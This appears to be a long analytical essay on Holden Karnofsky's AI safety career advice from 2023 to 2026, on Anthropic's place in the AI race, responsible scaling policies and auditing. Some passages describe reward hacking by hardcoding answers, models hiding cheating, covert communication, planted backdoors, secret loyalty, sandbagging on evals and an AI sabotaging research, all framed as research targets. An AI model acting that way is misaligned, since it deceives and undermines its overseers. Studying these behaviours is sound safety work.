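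Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He considered the argument that a company should follow the policy it would want all its rivals to follow, and answered in a footnote that some rivals plan to "charge ahead regardless" of whether Anthropic holds back.

Grace's table gives this reply some support, because in it, if your rival is certain to build, you do better by building too unless the chance of disaster is above 90%. So the reply is an adequate answer to the claim that Anthropic could end the race by leaving it.

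But the table allows only two choices, and a real company can also put more of its effort into safety. Grace built a second model, in a spreadsheet, where each side divides its effort between safety and speed. She chose assumptions that seem to favour racing. She assumed that AI that isn't aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but the rival benefits from half of that safety work.

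In this model, you do best by spending everything on safety, even though the rival never slows down. You lose your chance of winning but bring the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more. This result depends heavily on how much your safety work helps the rival. A rival that ignored published safety research would benefit much less, and staying in the race might then be better. Still, the model shows that knowing a rival is determined isn't enough to decide what a careful company should do.

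Karnofsky's reply also covers only what companies would choose to do, and governments can impose limits that companies wouldn't choose. If rivals will never slow down voluntarily, the case for regulation is stronger. Persuasion might work as well, since a company may be racing because its leaders think the danger is small. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would slow things down considerably, though she admitted she had little evidence. Karnofsky's claim about rivals is a judgement about how those leaders would respond. He had better access to some of them than most people did, but also more reason to want the claim to be true.

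The reply leaves out how adding another capable company affects the speed of the others. Rivals that would never stop developing AI might still go faster to keep up with Anthropic. Someone who joins Anthropic to help it grow would contribute to that speedup, whatever the rivals would do if the company disappeared.

### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. Before starting, he published a long account of his reasons, with about as many doubts as arguments for joining.

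He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, although he was less sure than he would have liked. He considered it unusually likely to do the kind of good Karnofsky had hoped for from a careful AI project and to set an example for the industry, and he expected these benefits to outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but noted that this comparison is misleading unless one also asks what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

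Carlsmith also thought that working there could be right even if the company did more harm than good. He wrote that people who join an organisation should normally expect to strengthen what it is already doing, but that someone whose own work pulls in a better direction can be an exception. He had in mind safety researchers he knew at Anthropic and elsewhere.

This distinction helps in judging the jobs Karnofsky had called debatable. A safety researcher at a harmful company might still do good through the research. An accountant or a salesperson mostly makes the company better at what it already does. The case for their job therefore depends almost entirely on whether the company is harmful, so they have more need than the researcher to judge Company X correctly.

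Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed the only viable justification for trying to build it was that someone else might do so anyway, and that a wiser world would forbid all the companies, including Anthropic, from building it. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

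Karnofsky took some precautions. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the company's shares lost their value.

Readers also argued about the influence of shares. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one Anthropic employee said money didn't noticeably affect their decisions when they argued internally for something commercially costly. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that this was a risk and that outsiders would find it plausible. Karnofsky's position has the same problem. Disclosure lets readers allow for a bias, but it doesn't tell them how large the bias is.

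One reader thought Carlsmith had written a complete justification for not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. The reader also complained that he had overlooked opposing the company from outside, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith had in fact discussed outside work to restrain AI. He thought it extremely important, but not the only thing safety-minded people should do, and he believed people inside companies could help with it. He did not explain why he in particular would do more good inside than as a public advocate, saying he would keep his thinking about his alternatives private.

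### How much time a careful company can buy

By late 2026, critics were focusing more on whether Anthropic's strategy could work even if its intentions were good. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, Anthropic looks very good to people who think AI safety mainly needs competent organisations that care about it, but much less reassuring to people who think the technical problems are too hard for that to be enough. Grace and Karnofsky had disagreed in much the same way about whether it matters who switches the AI on.

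The most detailed criticism came on 29 November from a LessWrong user, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. CA23 expects it to then pause, use up its lead over rivals on alignment research, and let AI improve itself very quickly, in the hope of taking some decisive action that makes the world safe.

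CA23 doubted that Anthropic would have much of a lead to use up, and expected less than a month. That would seriously weaken the argument about Company X. A careful company that is a year ahead can stop to investigate a warning sign, but with a lead of three weeks it can hardly finish a difficult experiment before it has to choose between continuing and falling behind. Automated researchers might get a lot done in three weeks, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

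CA23 also argued in the company's favour that commercial success helps it influence policy, and that the company has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices. Neither benefit requires a long lead. Both fit Karnofsky's claim about rivals, since a company that refuses to slow down may still copy a safety test that takes few resources.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, argued that being safer than the competition is not enough. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Applicants can partly check whether a company meets this duty by looking at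 which laws it supports and what its leaders say publicly about the danger.

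## How Karnofsky changed the advice, 2024 to 2026

Karnofsky returned to Cold Takes in January 2024, after almost a year away, with *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*. He wrote that he had once found it hard to point to concrete ways to help, but that this was changing. He said established organisations with fairly clear goals now had a good number of jobs suited to people who knew little about AI or its risks.

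### The job list of January 2024

The UK government's AI Safety Institute was looking for engineers and cybersecurity staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress offered fellowships in Washington that lead to US policy jobs. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had openings in alignment research and on teams that prepare for dangerous AI abilities. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had a few jobs for engineers. Karnofsky thought software engineers were especially valuable and didn't need experience with AI.

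Karnofsky chose employers with a strong focus on AI and at least ten open roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. He made exceptions for METR, which he advised, and for another organisation that had no more than five roles but seemed to belong. He said the list was close to the one he would have drawn up from memory. This similarity isn't much of a check on his judgement, since he added employers he liked when the rule left them out. Counting vacancies also favours big employers, and it measures how fast they are hiring, which may have little to do with how much good one more employee would do. But it is a sensible place to start for someone who wants a job.

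Many of the jobs served a plan that Karnofsky had been working on for the past year. Researchers would develop evals, which test what an AI system can do, such as give detailed instructions for building a bioweapon. Companies would routinely run these tests on their most advanced models, either by choice or because regulators required it. A worrying result would trigger safeguards. For example, a model that could help with bioweapons would need protection from thieves and from users trying to trick it. Ideally, an international regime similar to the one against the spread of nuclear weapons would eventually enforce these rules. Karnofsky didn't think companies could police themselves in the long run, but he thought their own policies were a good way to work out the details.

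In the 2023 guide, Karnofsky listed developing safety standards among the projects for people who need very little guidance. Eleven months later, people could apply for a job doing it. The plan was weakest on safeguards. Karnofsky admitted that the most dangerous AI abilities might require protections that nobody yet knew how to build.

### Work with a clear goal

He took the idea much further in July 2025, in the interview with 80,000 Hours in which he defended Anthropic's place in the AI race. 80,000 Hours counted 39 projects he was excited about. He called this kind of work "well-scoped object-level work", meaning AI safety tasks with a clear goal and a visible result, and he had written a document titled *Examples of well-scoped object-level work for reducing AI risk*.

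Karnofsky contrasted these tasks with the theorising and community building of about 2016, when praise for a colleague's work at Open Philanthropy was only an opinion. By 2025, someone could join an organisation, get a manager and a problem to solve, and find out whether their solution worked. He thought this was healthier for most people. It also opened the field to people who don't want to set their own direction. Five years earlier, funders had most wanted people who could start organisations, but now he advised most people to look through vacancies at existing ones and pick somewhere they liked. Karnofsky said that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them", a line Wiblin quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

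One of his examples was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to look as if it has done a task. A model told to write an app might put the expected answers into the code. Developers can try telling the model during training that such tricks are fine, and afterwards that they aren't. Training then rewards the model for something it had permission to do, so it doesn't learn to break the rules. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent, and a team can check by counting the tricks before and after.

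The count can mislead because a model that seems to cheat less may have become better at hiding it (the Lance Armstrong problem). Karnofsky accepted this but thought the models of 2025 were flaky enough for researchers to make some real observations. If so, the feedback will become less reliable as models improve. It also shows only whether a technique works on today's models, while people who worry about catastrophe mostly care about later ones.

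Some of the 39 projects have much weaker feedback. Karnofsky called research on the welfare of AI models "really tractable", and Wiblin asked how anyone could know whether a model is having a good or bad time. Karnofsky replied that people may never settle whether AIs are conscious, but they can ask a model about its preferences in different ways, see whether the answers agree, and give it the option of ending a conversation. It is much harder to check whether that option did the model any good than to check that it works.

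### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| Kind of work | The 2023 guide | The 2025 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | First on the list of jobs | Much stronger support |
| Security | Stop the theft of model weights | Put more emphasis on preventing sabotage |
| Federal policy | Valuable, with few concrete proposals so far | Slightly too many people |
| Public warnings | The first suggestion for people who keep their jobs | Fine, but one more may add little |
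| Company safety policies | A project for someone to develop | Widespread, with mixed results |

Karnofsky's view of alignment research changed the most. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to be rather negative about it and hadn't expected much from the work Open Philanthropy funded. These doubts were hardly evident in the 2023 guide. He now wanted to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it".

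The main reason was that by 2025, researchers could experiment on the model organisms he had suggested in 2023. He asked whether models can communicate with each other in a way that people can't detect, hide backdoors in the code they write, or stay secretly loyal to someone. Researchers can train a model to do one of these things and then try to stop it. He also wanted tests for whether a model could pretend to be less capable than it is, because without them the evals in his 2024 plan could give false reassurance.

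On security, Karnofsky had begun to think that he and others had overemphasized theft. He imagined ten AI companies with similarly capable models. If only three make their weights impossible to steal, a state can steal from one of the other seven, so there is almost no benefit until all ten do it. But protecting only three companies against sabotage is still useful, because people can rely on their models even if an attacker has put backdoors into the other seven companies' models.

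Suppose each of ten companies independently has a 90% chance of withstanding an attack. A thief who tries all ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one model, while a saboteur who tries all ten leaves nine models intact on average.

The example assumes that the ten models are about equally good. If one company is well ahead, protecting its weights is worth a lot even if nobody else does the same. Karnofsky had a careful company with a lead in mind when he wrote about theft in 2023. Reliable models also help much less if customers can't identify them. But he also worried about sabotage because the attacker could be an AI. A system that does most of a company's research would be in a good position to make the next model loyal to itself. Many of the defences against theft and sabotage overlap, so a security engineer who had followed the 2023 advice wouldn't have to start again.

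His advice on policy changed more quickly. In January 2024 he recommended fellowships in Washington. Eighteen months later, he thought slightly too many people were going into policy, especially federal policy, because they saw it as the obvious alternative to alignment research. He found the political environment unwelcoming and suspected that any improvement would come largely from outside factors.

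Karnofsky still believed that the risk from AI couldn't become very low without government action. But at Open Philanthropy he had seen how much easier it is to change companies than government policy. Campaigners for farm animals had persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, sometimes with about ten protesters, because the promise cost the companies less than bad publicity would. He guessed that companies had kept half of these promises, maybe more. He wanted people to find similar measures for AI that would reduce risk without making a company uncompetitive.

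He had similar doubts about public warnings. He didn't object to people saying loudly that AI is frightening, and often said so himself. But when others got excited about such statements, he wondered whether they were pleased that the risk was falling or just that someone agreed with them. It's a fair question, though public agreement may eventually reduce the risk. Karnofsky himself hoped for more political will to regulate AI, and it is hard to see how that would develop without public worry.

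### Scaling policies and the promise to pause

The safety standards that Karnofsky wanted in 2023 mostly took the form of responsible scaling policies, in which a company says which safeguards it will need once its models have particular dangerous abilities. He developed the idea that year with METR and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and nearly all the leading companies later adopted some version of it.

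Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the policies had made companies take safeguards more seriously. When Anthropic adopted its policy, the security team said it couldn't comply without more people, and it got them. The policy also led Anthropic to work more on defences against jailbreaks, the tricks users play to get a model to break its rules. Most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from the policies. These are real benefits, although the examples of better safeguards all came from Anthropic, where he worked.

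The promise to pause was less successful. Many people thought a company with such a policy would stop developing AI if it couldn't make its next model safe, whatever its rivals did. Karnofsky said this was never the intention. METR's original proposal had an escape clause that let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead, as long as it was open about what it was doing. But people had good reason to read the policies as promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place.

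Karnofsky thought a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may barely reduce the risk. Some companies had also promised things they wouldn't do, then found that outsiders treated any revision as a betrayal. Wiblin suggested that if all the companies made the same promise, they could pause together. Karnofsky agreed this should be possible if each company was continuing only because the others were, but not if one or two of them didn't care. A promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous also gives the company a strong reason to decide that the model isn't dangerous.

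Karnofsky led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and in places they differ greatly from its own commitments. For example, it thinks that once AI can automate AI research, every leading developer should be able to make a strong case that even a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Its own commitment is to carry out ambitious research projects on how to achieve that kind of security.

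Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it calls Roadmaps, and Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are. The goals aren't binding, but the company publicly grades its progress toward them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history.

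GovAI, a research centre Karnofsky had worked with, was cautiously positive. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its researchers argued that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. They also pointed out that the new documents still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

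On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the old promise, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next frontier model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the training delay at six weeks but said he could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This fits Karnofsky's view that a company can pause when it makes sense to, without having promised to. But six weeks is short and the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its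 next AI model*), whereas people wanted a binding promise for the cases in which stopping would be expensive.

### Helping or harming

With good feedback, people can tell whether they have done their task, but they may still not know whether the task made the world safer. Karnofsky was far less confident about the work's effect on safety. When Wiblin asked whether someone doing well-scoped work could be about 60% sure of helping, or more like 51%, Karnofsky thought even 51% was too optimistic for anyone trying to improve the very long-run future.

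Karnofsky took alignment research as an example. A promising technique might draw people away from a better one, or give a company enough false confidence to build something dangerous. It might also work well and help a small group seize power, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is useful to whoever gives them. Even an excellent researcher might do harm just by annoying the wrong person. Wiblin thought the chance of helping was closer to 60% if one looked only a few decades ahead. Karnofsky mostly agreed, but said that people who wanted to be fairly sure of doing some good should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare.

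Wiblin then objected that if every AI safety project in the world doubled in size, he would be much more than 51% confident that things would go better. He asked how each person's work could then be almost a coin toss. Karnofsky answered that the noise shrinks as the sample grows. If 1,000 people do equally important work, and each has an independent 51% chance of helping, there is roughly a 74% chance that more of them help than harm. With 10,000 people, the chance is about 98%.

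This works only if people's mistakes are mostly independent. Many people in AI safety read the same blogs, have the same funders and work for the same few companies. If one of them is wrong about something basic, such as whether a careful company should take part in the race, most of the others will be too, and adding more people will make things worse. Karnofsky claimed only that some of the errors are unrelated or cancel out. That is plausible when, for example, one person works to stop AIs from taking over and another works to stop people from using AI to take over. It is also a reason to choose a neglected project over a popular one.

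### The advice in 2026

In 2023, Karnofsky expected safety standards to create jobs for outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

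So the job he foresaw will soon exist at six large companies, though it's less clear how much good an auditor will be able to do. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). And since each company hires its own auditor, one that is too strict could lose a client. Karnofsky had also worried that outsiders know less about a model than the company that built it. There has been some progress on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

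Amodei wants US legislation to include embedded evaluators too, along with risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the pace of AI development. The prospects for legislation improved after the elections of November 2026, which makes Karnofsky's 2025 remark about federal policy look badly timed. He wasn't exactly wrong, since he had allowed that the environment might change. But someone who took one of his recommended fellowships in 2024 could by now have more than two years of experience in Washington, while someone he discouraged in 2025 would just be starting. Karnofsky said in 2023 that government careers probably take a long time to have an impact, so how welcoming the government is in a particular year is a poor guide to whether to start one.

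Events have also given some reason to doubt Karnofsky's view of hacking. In 2025, he made AI-assisted cyberattacks a fairly low priority because past attacks had rarely caused anything he would call a catastrophe and defenders could always respond. By December 2026, AI companies' discoveries about cryptography had led the White House to assure the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". No catastrophe had followed, so he may still prove right, and his list included work on finding and fixing security flaws anyway.

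Automation is a bigger problem for the advice about well-scoped work. A task with a clear goal and an easily checked result is also one of the easiest to hand over to an AI. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Karnofsky had recommended just this kind of project, but its success probably left less work for the next person who is good at finding jailbreaks.

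Karnofsky anticipated some of this. His 2025 list included training AIs to do alignment research, and he wanted security measures to stop them from sabotaging it. In its current policy, Anthropic plans for the point when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Companies would then need people mainly to decide what the AI researchers should work on and whether to believe their results. That work would be more like the AI safety jobs of 2016, because it provides less feedback and probably suits fewer people.
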